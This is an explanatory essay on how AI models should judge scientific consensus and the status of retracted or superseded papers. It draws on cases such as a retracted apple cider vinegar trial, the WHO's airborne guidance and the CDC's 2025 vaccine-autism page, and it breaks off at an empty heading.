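# What counts as the settled record when an AI system defers to expert consensus

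## Background: the scientific record and how a language model holds it

Developers often instruct AI systems to follow expert consensus on questions of fact. A system has to infer that consensus from documents, and its answer depends on which documents it counts.

A chatbot asked whether apple cider vinegar helps people lose weight could cite one journal article for a loss of about 7 kilograms and another for about 1, and the first answer would rest partly on a retracted paper. That paper, published in *BMJ Nutrition, Prevention & Health* in March 2024, reported a Lebanese trial in which overweight and obese people aged 12 to 25 drank the vinegar daily for 12 weeks and lost 6 to 8 kilograms on average. *Effect of Apple Cider Vinegar Intake on Body Composition in Humans* (Castagna, Ferro and colleagues, 2025), published on 19 September 2025, pooled ten trials, including the Lebanese one, and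 estimated an average loss of about 7.4 kilograms. Four days later the journal retracted the Lebanese trial. *Vinegar Consumption and Health*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, does not list that trial among its 12 trials on weight, and its estimate is about 1 kilogram. The two reviews cover different trials and kinds of vinegar, so the retracted paper cannot account for the whole gap.

A field's settled record is the set of findings and documents that the field treats as standing on a given date. Each document in or around that record has a status: it stands, editors have corrected, questioned or retracted it, or something newer has replaced it.

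### The life of a paper

Many papers first appear as preprints, which are manuscripts that researchers post publicly before peer review. In peer review, a journal editor sends the submitted manuscript to other specialists in the field, who look for errors and gaps and advise the editor to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Reviewers mostly work from the manuscript and seldom rerun the analysis, so a paper can pass with faults that only the raw data would reveal. If the editor accepts the paper, the publisher edits and typesets it and issues the version of record. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of recommendations from a US standards body for publishing and libraries, defines the version of record as the fixed version that a publisher formally declares published. The preprint usually stays online and may differ from it.

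A correction fixes an error in a paper that still stands. Cambridge University Press calls it a corrigendum when the author made the error and an erratum when the journal or publisher did. In *Corrections and Version Control*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks journals to post a new version, archive the old ones and direct citations to the latest. It limits corrections to errors of fact that someone should have recognised at the time of publication. If an honest error changes the conclusions but the underlying science looks valid, a journal can retract the paper and republish a corrected version.

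When an editor has credible doubts about a paper but too little information to act on them, the journal can publish an expression of concern, a warning that the paper may be unreliable. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, issued separate guidance on these warnings in 2025. COPE recommends a warning when an investigation will take several months, according to *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, an article from Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn research. The editors may then clear, correct or retract the paper. If they cannot resolve the doubts, the warning can stay permanently.

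The vinegar trial never received an expression of concern. James Heathers, a research integrity consultant, published an analysis of its flaws in May 2024. In June, he and two other researchers sent the journal a letter, which it printed in February 2025. Between those dates, the journal published a reply in which two of the trial's authors defended their methods. The journal retracted the paper about sixteen months after Heathers's analysis, and until then the paper's formal status showed no sign of a problem. In Retraction Watch's *Study on apple cider vinegar for weight loss retracted* (2025), the biostatistician Andrew Brown called the lack of an expression of concern disappointing, because the paper could mislead readers while the journal was still evaluating it.

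A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper to warn readers that they can no longer rely on its findings, whether because of honest error or misconduct. The journal publishes the retraction notice separately from the paper. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* asks journals to keep the retracted paper public, label it as retracted in the abstract, full text and PDF, and link the paper and notice to each other. Publishers remove the text altogether only in rare cases, such as under a court order. Retractions are still uncommon relative to the size of the literature, but Retraction Watch (2025) had more than 60,000 in its database by July 2025.

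The integrity team at BMJ Group, which published the vinegar study, sent it to statisticians, who could not reproduce the results and found data patterns that did not fit random assignment of participants. The authors called the errors honest mistakes and agreed to the retraction. BMJ Group asked journalists to stop using the findings, which it said the media still frequently mentioned.

### Retracted papers, superseded papers and refuted claims

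Most papers age without ever receiving any of these notices. A superseded document is one that a later version or newer guidance has replaced, though nobody has withdrawn it. A clinician who followed a treatment guideline in the year it came out did nothing wrong, even if the same body reissued it with different advice five years later. Old papers tend to carry no warning because, under the medical editors' rule, evolving science is not an error and needs no correction. This makes supersession harder to detect than retraction, since a reader often learns that a document is out of date only by finding the newer one.

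A paper can remain in the scientific record after its claim has been refuted. In December 2010 the journal *Science* published a paper on a bacterium that could supposedly use arsenic in place of phosphorus, an element in all known life. Two papers in 2012 described failed attempts to replicate the findings, and many scientists attributed the original result to contaminated materials. *Science* did not retract the paper until July 2025. Its editors explained that in 2012 the journal used retraction only to alert readers to data manipulation or when authors had something to report. It has since begun to retract papers whose experiments do not support their key conclusions, even without fraud.

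Most of the authors object to the retraction and stand by their data. One of them, Ariel Anbar, argues in Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) that the team answered the contamination charge years ago, and that journals would have to retract half the literature if disputes over interpretation were grounds for retraction. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper appeared, would like journals to retract clearly incorrect papers much more often. The two sides disagree about what a retraction is for. The editors retracted the paper thirteen years after the failed replications, acting on critiques that had been in print for over a decade.

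A retraction removes one piece of evidence for a claim but does not show that the claim is false. Although the vinegar trial was retracted, other trials still report some weight loss, so there is still evidence that vinegar has a small effect.

### Reviews, guidelines and grey literature

A systematic review is usually a better guide to what a field believes than a single study. It collects all the studies on one question by a method fixed in advance, and often combines their results statistically in a meta-analysis. For example, Castagna and colleagues registered their plan, searched four databases, and narrowed 2,961 records to ten trials. Two of the researchers independently rated each trial's risk of bias before the team pooled the results.

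The procedure guards against cherry-picking, but its result reflects the literature only as of the last search, and faults in the included studies carry over into it. The team last searched on 27 March 2025, when the Lebanese trial had not yet been retracted, although the journal had printed the critics' letter the month before. The team's criteria also excluded trials involving children or adolescents, so they should have left out the Lebanese trial, which enrolled 12-year-olds, whether or not it had been retracted.

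Clinical guidelines recommend what doctors should do. A panel, usually convened by a professional society or public agency, starts from systematic reviews and weighs benefits against harms, cost and patients' preferences. The resulting guideline is often the closest thing medicine has to an official statement of consensus, but it lags behind the evidence because the panel has to wait for systematic reviews, which can only be done after the trials.

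Grey literature is work issued outside journals and commercial publishers, such as agency reports, theses and trial registrations. Some of it, such as national statistics, has no counterpart in journals. In a trial registration, researchers state publicly, before the trial begins, what they intend to measure, so that readers can later compare the plan with the published result. The vinegar trial was not registered, which breached the publisher's policy. Agencies revise and withdraw their documents in their own ways, and journal notices do not cover them.

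### What a model keeps from training

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The finished model consists of those parameters. It does not store a copy of the training text, although it may be able to recite passages that occurred often. Closed-book answering means answering from the parameters alone, without search or supplied documents.

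This way of storing knowledge works better for widely repeated facts than for the status of papers. To handle the vinegar question closed-book, a model must connect the figure of 6 to 8 kilograms to a particular trial, and that trial to its retraction by the journal. The figure may appear in a news story from 2024 and the retraction in a notice from 2025 that does not repeat the figure. Training does not guarantee that the model will link the two. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, suggests that a model may store information about a retraction in a form that it does not often retrieve when given the paper's title and abstract.

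Research on other kinds of facts makes this plausible. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned two related facts from separate documents failed to combine them unless they wrote out the intermediate step. Models sometimes succeeded without that step when both facts had appeared in the same document. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the same skill barely emerged even in its largest training runs, which used models with eight billion parameters. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model retrieved the connecting fact correctly, but its later layers often did not use it. None of these experiments involved retractions, and today's leading models are much larger than eight billion parameters. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also name the trial in one step and recall the retraction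 in the next.

Labelling retracted papers properly should also help. If the training text includes a copy of the paper with "retracted" printed across it, the finding and its withdrawal appear in the same document. Copies that other sites made before the retraction don't have this label.

Repetition makes a model even more likely to favour the old finding. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) concludes that what a model learns depends heavily on how often a fact appears in its training text. Where texts conflict, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that models prefer formal writing and claims that agree with most of the data. A retracted paper is formal writing, and later papers often continue to cite it. Only about 5% of citations to retracted publications acknowledge the retraction, according to Bakker (2025), in *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals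 and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*. The vinegar trial had just three citations when it was retracted, so the repetition of its finding comes mostly from the press.

A model may hold both the old fact and the new one and still answer with the old. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, documented this for facts such as who holds a public office. Adding a date to the question often led the model to give the newer name. The researchers suspect that models give the older fact because they have seen it more often, but tested this only indirectly.

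A language model reads and predicts word-pieces called tokens. The word "retraction" can matter a great deal to the model's output if it appears beside a paper's title often enough, but for most retracted papers it probably doesn't appear that often. The librarian Elizabeth-Marie Helms therefore goes slightly too far when she asks, in a quote from the Swiss magazine Horizons' *AI doesn’t recognise when an article has been retracted*, "What is ‘retraction’ to a Large Language Model but another token?"

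### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers seldom extend it after release, because further training on new text can make the model worse at what it already does well. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model's knowledge as effectively fixed until the next release.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information through July 2025, but that its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. The vinegar retraction of September 2025 came after both dates, so the model could not have learned of it in training or worked it out by reasoning. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026, apparently as the cutoff, for the four models available in October 2026. The retraction notice could have been in their training data, but they may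 not have learned it.

A stated cutoff can also make a model look more current than it is. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured which month's text each model predicted best. They call that month the model's effective cutoff. The RedPajama models best predicted versions from 2019, although their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. New web crawls contain many old pages, and the filters that remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly, so older wording outnumbers newer wording. The models in that study are several generations old, but the mechanism applies to any model trained on web text. A retraction published well before the stated cutoff may still be far outnumbered in the training data by copies of earlier text.

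### Retrieval

The other way for a model to reach the record is retrieval, in which software fetches documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to read. Most chatbots with web search work this way. Retrieval lets the model use documents published after its training cutoff, and it can give the model a paper's retraction notice directly.

A search returns documents without establishing which ones count. A search on vinegar and weight loss could return the 2024 news stories, the retraction notice, the review that pooled the retracted trial, and the later review that left it out. If the notice is missing, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. If the notice is there, the model still has to infer that it undermines a number in one of the other documents, which may never mention a retraction.

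### The decisions in order

To answer the vinegar question well, a model, or the people who build and test it, must settle six things:

1. Whose agreement counts as the consensus, and where that agreement is written down.
2. Whether each paper behind the answer still stands, which usually means consulting a database that records status, since researchers have measured how poorly models do from memory.
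3. What a retraction or correction does to the claim, given that other evidence may still support it.
4. How much weight to give preprints, official reports and other work from outside the journals.
5. Whether the record has moved since the model's training ended.
6. How confident the answer should be, and what would justify changing it.

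## Choosing whose agreement counts as consensus

A developer who tells a model to follow expert consensus still has to decide which experts count and how to tell whether they agree. People usually establish agreement by counting published papers, reading systematic reviews or an assessment body's reports, looking up an official agency's position, or polling scientists. On most questions, these methods all give the same answer. When they differ, the model's answer depends on which one its developers had in mind.

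### Counting papers

The best-known count is in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, a 2013 paper by John Cook and colleagues. Volunteers read 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that matched the search terms "global warming" or "global climate change". About 32.6% of the abstracts endorsed the view that humans are causing warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% expressed uncertainty and 66.4% took no position. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed human causation. Cook's team also asked the papers' authors to rate their own work. About 1,200 replied, covering 2,142 papers, and by their ratings 97.2% of the papers that took a position endorsed human causation.

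The 97% figure leaves out the two thirds of abstracts that took no position, and critics objected to this. But researchers seldom restate what their readers already accept, so an abstract that takes no position is poor evidence of doubt. Researchers' ratings of their own full papers support this interpretation. The share with no position fell to 35.5%, and the level of endorsement hardly changed.

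A better objection is that most of the abstracts that endorsed human-caused warming did so implicitly, or without putting a number on the human share. David Legates and colleagues went through the same data and counted only 41 abstracts that explicitly attributed most of the warming since 1950 to humans. They divided 41 by the full 11,944, which again treats silence as disagreement. But they were right that people often attach the 97% to a stronger claim than the one the volunteers rated, so a model that quotes the figure should also state the rated claim.

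Counting papers has other weaknesses. A prolific laboratory is counted many times, and a paper still counts after its author has changed their mind. Cook's figure also averages over two decades. Mark Lynas and colleagues sampled 3,000 climate papers published from 2012 onwards and found only four that were sceptical that humans are causing climate change.

Training a language model on web text amounts to a crude count of this kind, in which nobody checks for duplicates or relevance. Li and colleagues found that models favour claims that agree with most of their data, which suggests that a model will often answer with the most repeated view unless something steers it towards a better measure of consensus.

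### Reviews and assessment bodies

In a systematic review, agreement comes from weighing studies by quality, so one large trial can outweigh ten small ones. Reviewers often grade their certainty in the result, from high to very low. Readers go wrong when they mistake inconclusive evidence for evidence of no effect. After the review organisation Cochrane updated its review of masks and respiratory viruses in 2023, many commentators said that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, had to explain that the trials were inconclusive. A model that summarises a long review in one sentence can easily make the same mistake.

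An assessment body convenes specialists to judge a whole field. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988, does no research of its own. For its 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications and responded to about 78,000 review comments. Government delegates then approved the summary line by line. In the findings, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. This gives a model a dated expert estimate of how likely a specific claim is, which few other sources offer.

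The procedure is slow, and the 2021 volume covered only literature accepted by that January. It also lets errors through. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim taken from a campaign group's report, and it did not express regret for the error until 2010. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the pursuit of agreement had also hidden the most dangerous possibility. The panel had projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but it left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because its authors could not agree on how to model them. A consensus report may therefore be a better guide to the central estimate than to the extremes.

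### Official agencies

Health agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) form positions through their staff and advisory committees. They publish on far more questions than the IPCC does, in language the public can use, so a chatbot will often find an agency page first.

An agency's leaders can change its position, or replace the people who advise on it, without any new research. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on immunisation. Agencies also write to influence behaviour, so a statement that discourages panic or preserves a scarce supply of masks may be sensible policy but still misstate the evidence.

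### Polling scientists

A poll measures agreement directly, but its result depends on who gets the questionnaire. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman surveyed earth scientists for a paper published in 2009 and received 3,146 replies. Overall, 82% thought human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. The figure was 47% among economic geologists and 75 out of 77 among climatologists who published mainly on climate change.

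The philosopher Peter Vickers argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that a claim will almost certainly last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact and their community is large, international and diverse. To measure agreement on that scale, he and colleagues built a network in which a coordinator at each institution emails the scientists there a single statement and asks how strongly they agree. Responding takes about ten seconds. In June 2023 they asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and 6,807 replied.

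A response rate of 34% is high for an email survey, and the survey is short enough for organisers to repeat as opinion shifts. But the pilot tested a claim that hardly any scientist disputes, so it showed mainly that the method is practical. Two thirds of the scientists did not answer, and on a divisive question they might differ from those who did. Many respondents would also be judging a question outside their field, so they would be deferring to specialists too. Almost none of the questions people ask a chatbot have been polled this way.

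### The deference principle

Philosophers of probability have a precise account of what it means to defer. Haim Gaifman set it out in 1988, and Ned Hall developed it in later work. Let P stand for the probabilities of the person or model doing the deferring, and let A be some claim. To treat someone as an expert about A is to satisfy

P(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x

A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and the vertical bar means "given that". If a model learns that a guideline panel has a credence of 0.9 that vinegar causes some weight loss, the model's own probability should become 0.9. If the panel's credence is unknown, the model should average the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, if it assigns a two-thirds chance to the panel's credence being 0.9 and a one-third chance to it being 0.6, its own probability should be 0.8.

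In *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004), Hall distinguishes two reasons for treating someone this way. A database-expert has more information than you do. An analyst-expert is better at working out what the information shows. A nurse who has seen a patient's test result is a database-expert for a statistician who has not, while the statistician may be an analyst-expert for the nurse once both have the result in hand. Deferring to an analyst takes a different formula, because you may have evidence that the analyst lacks:

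P(A | E, and the expert's credence in A given E is x) = x

Here E is your own evidence, and x is the credence that the expert would have after taking E into account.

The distinction matters for language models because a model has been trained on more papers than any committee could read, so the committee has little extra data to offer on older published work. The committee may still interpret that work better, and it may have seen unpublished trial data or papers from after the model's training cutoff. The second formula also covers evidence that has arrived since the experts finished. Castagna and colleagues estimated a loss of 7.4 kilograms four days before the journal retracted one of their ten trials. A model that knows of the retraction should ask what the team would conclude without that trial instead of copying the published estimate, because the team didn't know of the retraction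 when it made that estimate.

### Why the principle needs a body and a date

The formula refers to "the expert" as if there were only one. Suppose one agency has a credence of 0.95 in a claim and another has 0.6. A model can satisfy the principle for each agency separately, but the principle doesn't specify what credence the model should adopt when it has both figures.

Dmitri Gallow proved in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* (2018) that taking a weighted average, which looks like the natural repair, fails. Call the two agencies' credences c₁ and c₂. Suppose that you adopt an agency's credence if you hear only that agency, and wc₁ + (1 − w)c₂ if you hear both, for some fixed weight w between 0 and 1. After hearing only the first, your probability has to equal the average of what you would think after hearing the second as well, so you must expect c₂, on average, to equal c₁. Likewise,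 once you know c₂, you must expect c₁, on average, to equal it. Both conditions can hold only if the average value of (c₁ − c₂)² is zero, which means that you were already certain the agencies would agree. Anyone who thinks the two agencies might disagree therefore has to rank them or stop treating at least one of them as an expert in the full sense.

The same problem arises when a single body holds different positions at different dates, but it can usually be solved. If an agency forgets nothing and changes its mind only by responding properly to new evidence, its later credence already reflects everything behind the earlier one, so a model should adopt the later one. This doesn't hold if the agency changed its position for another reason, such as an order from a minister. The newer statement then contains no extra information about the world, and may contain less. The instruction "defer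 to the CDC" therefore needs a date, as in "defer to the CDC's position as of October 2025", or a rule for choosing one, as in "defer to its latest position". Anyone using the latest position is assuming that the agency has been learning in the meantime.

### Telling experts apart

Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could choose between rival experts without sharing their knowledge. His *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence:

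- the arguments that the experts offer, including how well each answers the other
- how many other experts side with each
- what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman puts most hope in track records, because a layperson can often check a past prediction, such as the date of an eclipse, without understanding how the expert made it. A model with search can gather this evidence faster than a person can. The experts' arguments give it weaker evidence. Goldman's layperson looks at which side rebuts the other more readily, and a fluent writer can fake that, which is a particular worry for systems that favour formal prose.

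The number of people who endorse a claim is weaker evidence than it appears when some of them merely repeat others. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, hearing it from a thousand followers adds no evidence, since they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. If an expert is four times as likely to endorse a claim when it is true as when it is false, and you start at even odds, one endorsement raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second such expert who independently reaches the same verdict raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%, but one who merely repeats the first leaves them at 4 to 1.

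Jennifer Lackey has objected that hardly anyone merely repeats another person's view. A doctor who accepts a colleague's finding has usually made some judgement about that colleague, and that judgement adds some evidence. This is a fair point about people, but it barely applies to a web page that reproduces an agency's wording. Ten thousand such pages amount to about one piece of evidence, and a model that learned from all of them has no easy way to discount the copies. Sources are also often only partly independent. Two committees that separately read the same trials give good evidence about how to interpret them, but almost none about whether the trials were sound.

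### The WHO and airborne transmission

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." In a scientific brief issued the same week, it was more careful, writing that the virus spread mainly through droplets and contact but might spread through the air during certain hospital procedures. It also noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had reported no airborne transmission. A model deferring to the WHO that week would therefore have been more or less confident that the virus was not airborne, depending on whether it read the post or the brief.

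The dispute was partly about the word "airborne". Infection-control specialists reserved it for diseases such as measles, which spread through particles smaller than about 5 micrometres that drift across a room. They assumed anything larger fell to the ground within a metre or two. Aerosol scientists knew much larger particles can stay aloft, and they expected people to inhale the virus indoors. The lack of reported cases of airborne spread was weak evidence against them, since few investigators had looked for it.

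In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, with the support of 237 other scientists. Within days the WHO conceded that it could not rule out short-range aerosol transmission in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It revised its public guidance in April 2021 to say that people could catch the virus by inhaling it, and added the word "airborne" in December 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, its departing chief scientist, told *Science* in November 2022 that the WHO should have acted much earlier. In 2024 the WHO adopted a new vocabulary that dropped the 5-micrometre dividing line between droplets and aerosols.

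None of the usual measures would have settled the matter in March 2020. There were few papers to count, and nobody had polled the researchers. In a poll, infection-control doctors would probably have backed the WHO, and aerosol physicists would probably have disagreed with it. Goldman's questions would have helped a little, since the claim was about how particles move through air, where physicists had the better record. A model could reasonably have done no more than lower its confidence, because the evidence in the brief did not support the word "FACT".

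### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years the CDC's website said that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025 the agency changed the text to say that the absence of a link is "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research has not ruled out a role for infant vaccines. The agency kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", citing an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, Al Arabiya (2025) reported. Two days later Kennedy said he had personally ordered the change, according to Pharmacy Times. He accepted that large studies of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and of the preservative thimerosal had found no link, but said nobody had proved the absence of one.

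The agency revised the page again in 2026. Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*, reported in July that Cassidy was satisfied enough to back the nominee for CDC director, although the central sentence remained. In early September, the page still had that sentence and the old heading with an asterisk, but the agency had replaced the footnote's mention of the senator with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism.

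The CDC page *Autism and Vaccines* makes a real argument, and a model should be able to say where it goes wrong. The page cites four official reviews, from 1991 to 2021, that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The quotations appear to support this. But it then treats "too little evidence either way" as grounds for suspicion, which is the reverse of the mistake commentators made about masks. Studies of this kind can make a large effect very unlikely but cannot exclude every possible effect, so by the page's standard, no statement that a medicine does not cause some condition would ever count as evidence-based.

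The page also claims that no studies support the safety of infant vaccines with respect to autism. Yet in 2013 the CDC's own Frank DeStefano and two colleagues compared 256 children with autism and 752 without, and found no association between autism and the total amount of immune-stimulating material the children had received from vaccines in their first two years. For MMR, the page acknowledges that official reviews found strong evidence of no association, but argues that the underlying studies are flawed. It also cites a large Danish study that found no increase in developmental disorders with exposure to aluminium in vaccines, but highlights one subgroup from the supplement with a raised risk of Asperger's syndrome. A study that covers dozens of conditions and several subgroups will usually produce a few such results by chance.

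Specialists objected at once. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), issued with other national organisations, called the new wording false and pointed to dozens of high-quality studies covering millions of people. In December 2025 the WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed the research and reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism. History of Vaccines, which had treated the CDC as an authority, updated its article *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* within a week of the change, adding other authoritative sources. Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Kennedy's own research programme had yet to produce evidence of a link, even as President Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccination.

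This case is much easier than the WHO's. The CDC changed its position on a politician's instruction, without a new study to justify it, while the specialists and the WHO's committee did not change theirs. A model can identify these facts without evaluating the immunology itself.

No published test seems to have compared chatbots' answers before and after the change. Probably, models answering without search give the older CDC position because it appears far more often in their training data, while models with search sometimes retrieve the new page and repeat it. A useful test would ask each model the same questions with search on and off. It would also ask separately whether vaccines cause autism and what the CDC's position is, because good answers to those two questions now differ.

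### What developers write down

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents describing how their models should behave, but neither names a body as the final authority on factual questions. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found hardly any independent guidance on writing such documents.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, states that Claude should have calibrated uncertainty (confidence that matches how often it is right) based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should also "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and Anthropic considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. But because Claude talks to so many people at once, Anthropic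 also wants it to be wary of promoting its own views. The company adds that it may issue separate guidelines on weighing search results of differing reliability, and that it may not publish all its guidelines. Much of the guidance on which source to follow when sources conflict could therefore be unpublished.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) asked its models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". Where there were several views, the models were to give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two standards normally favor the same view. After the CDC's change they could conflict, because a claim had gained official acceptance without gaining evidence. OpenAI did not say which standard should prevail or what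 counts as a reliable source. Users and developers could also override the default, although OpenAI limited how far other companies could do so in ChatGPT.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This is relevant when a user writes that the CDC now says vaccines cause autism, which goes beyond what the agency has claimed. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the current edition, dated 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and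 judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The approach to factual questions has probably carried over, though the 2025 wording is no longer authoritative.

In Hall's terms, Anthropic asks Claude to act as its own analyst and to treat the positions of official bodies as strong evidence that other evidence may outweigh. OpenAI's 2025 text relied more on what others accept. That makes the answer easier to predict but gives the model less guidance when the accepted authority and the evidence conflict.

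### Whether to defer to official bodies

Predictability is one good reason to defer. If a developer tells a model to follow the national health agency, users, regulators and the developer can work out in advance what the model should answer, and testers can mark the answer right or wrong. An instruction to "follow the evidence" doesn't allow this, because two careful readers may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

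Official bodies are also accountable in ways that a model is not. They have named officials and published procedures, they answer to legislatures, and people can challenge them in court. These safeguards are imperfect. The CDC cited the Data Quality Act, a law meant to keep federal information accurate, to justify its new page. But when a model reaches an unusual conclusion on its own, there may be no record of why, and if the conclusion is wrong, the model can repeat it in millions of conversations before anyone notices.

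The strongest argument for deferring to official advice is that models make mistakes. A model that departs from that advice whenever its reading of the literature differs will sometimes do so because it relied on a retracted paper, used an outdated fact or gave in to a persistent user. For most medical questions, an agency's page is more likely to be right than a model that disagrees with it. Models are improving quickly, so this will not hold indefinitely, and it may already have changed for narrow technical questions where a model can check the underlying data.

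But deference passes on an agency's errors along with its knowledge. The WHO took nearly two years to use the word "airborne" in its public guidance, and a fully deferential model would have been wrong for just as long. Deference also lets whoever controls an agency change what chatbots tell the public by editing a web page. It doesn't settle which agency to follow when national bodies disagree, or when regulators differ from the WHO's cancer agency, as they have over the weedkiller glyphosate. Over time, if every chatbot repeats the official position and researchers and journalists rely on chatbots, their agreement with that position is no longer independent evidence for it.

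The disagreement is mainly about whether a model can distinguish an agency's failure from its own mistake. In the CDC's case, it could do this using public facts: when the position changed, who ordered the change, what new research accompanied it, and whether comparable bodies followed. In March 2020 the facts were less clear, and a model confident enough to overrule the WHO would probably have also overruled it on points where the WHO was right. This favours deferring by default and lowering confidence in the official position more on the basis of checkable warning signs like these than on the model's own reading of the studies.

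A model working this way would tell a parent that large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. It would add that the CDC's website has said otherwise since November 2025, on the health secretary's orders, and that the WHO's vaccine safety committee and the main autism organisations disagree with the CDC.

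## Checking whether a paper has been retracted or corrected

Agency positions and systematic reviews depend on individual papers, so a model that has chosen its authorities still has to check whether those papers have been retracted or corrected. Anyone can look this up for free, and a program can do it in seconds. Several organisations record retractions and corrections, but none has a complete record, so a careful check uses more than one source.

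### Who issues the notices

Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), the journal's editor has the final say on whether to retract a paper, unless the editor has a conflict of interest or is otherwise compromised. Publishers can help investigate, recommend an outcome and issue the notice jointly, but COPE wants to limit the influence of their business interests. It also says that retraction is not meant to punish authors.

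*Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*, a summary in Science Editor, lists grounds for retraction that include clear evidence of unreliable findings, plagiarism, duplicate publication, unethical research and unverifiable authorship. A paper retracted for duplicate publication may still be accurate. An editor can also retract a systematic review because its conclusions rely on retracted work.

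Publishers now sometimes retract hundreds or thousands of papers at once, often because of paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers to researchers. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that these batches can include papers whose authors had no part in the fraud. COPE now recommends offering those authors a new review before the retraction notices appear.

After an editor decides to retract a paper, the publisher can follow NISO's voluntary recommended practice for announcing the retraction. Under this practice, the publisher should add "RETRACTED:" to the start of the title, with the colon, because a dentistry paper might legitimately begin with "Retracted Teeth". It should also watermark the PDF, print the retraction date on the first page and make the notice free to read. Most importantly for software, the publisher should update the paper's metadata, the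 structured description (title, authors, dates, identifiers) that it sends to databases.

### How the retraction data became open

Retraction Watch has logged retractions since August 2010. Its *Building The Database* (2023) describes how staff searched scholarly databases and publishers' sites, read universities' misconduct reports and followed up tips from readers. In September 2023 Crossref, a membership organisation through which publishers register their papers, acquired the database and made it public. Under the agreement, Retraction Watch continues to update the data, which stays open, according to *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023), an announcement from EASE, an association of science editors. Crossref later merged the entries into its main service, the first time it had added anyone else's data to its own metadata.

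The database had about 43,000 retractions at the time of the purchase. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2024) put the total above 50,000 in August 2024. The total had passed 65,000 by June 2026 and 68,000 by mid-November. The database has grown by roughly 8,000 retractions a year since 2024, although some of the additions may be old retractions that the staff found late.

Some entries in the file are not retractions. Baas (2025), in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, started with the 55,237 items in the database on 15 August 2024 and kept 39,468 after dropping corrections and other notices, retractions that were clearly not the authors' fault, papers that journals had since republished, and items with no match in the citation index Scopus. A program that treats every row as a discredited paper will therefore raise many false alarms.

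### The lookup, step by step

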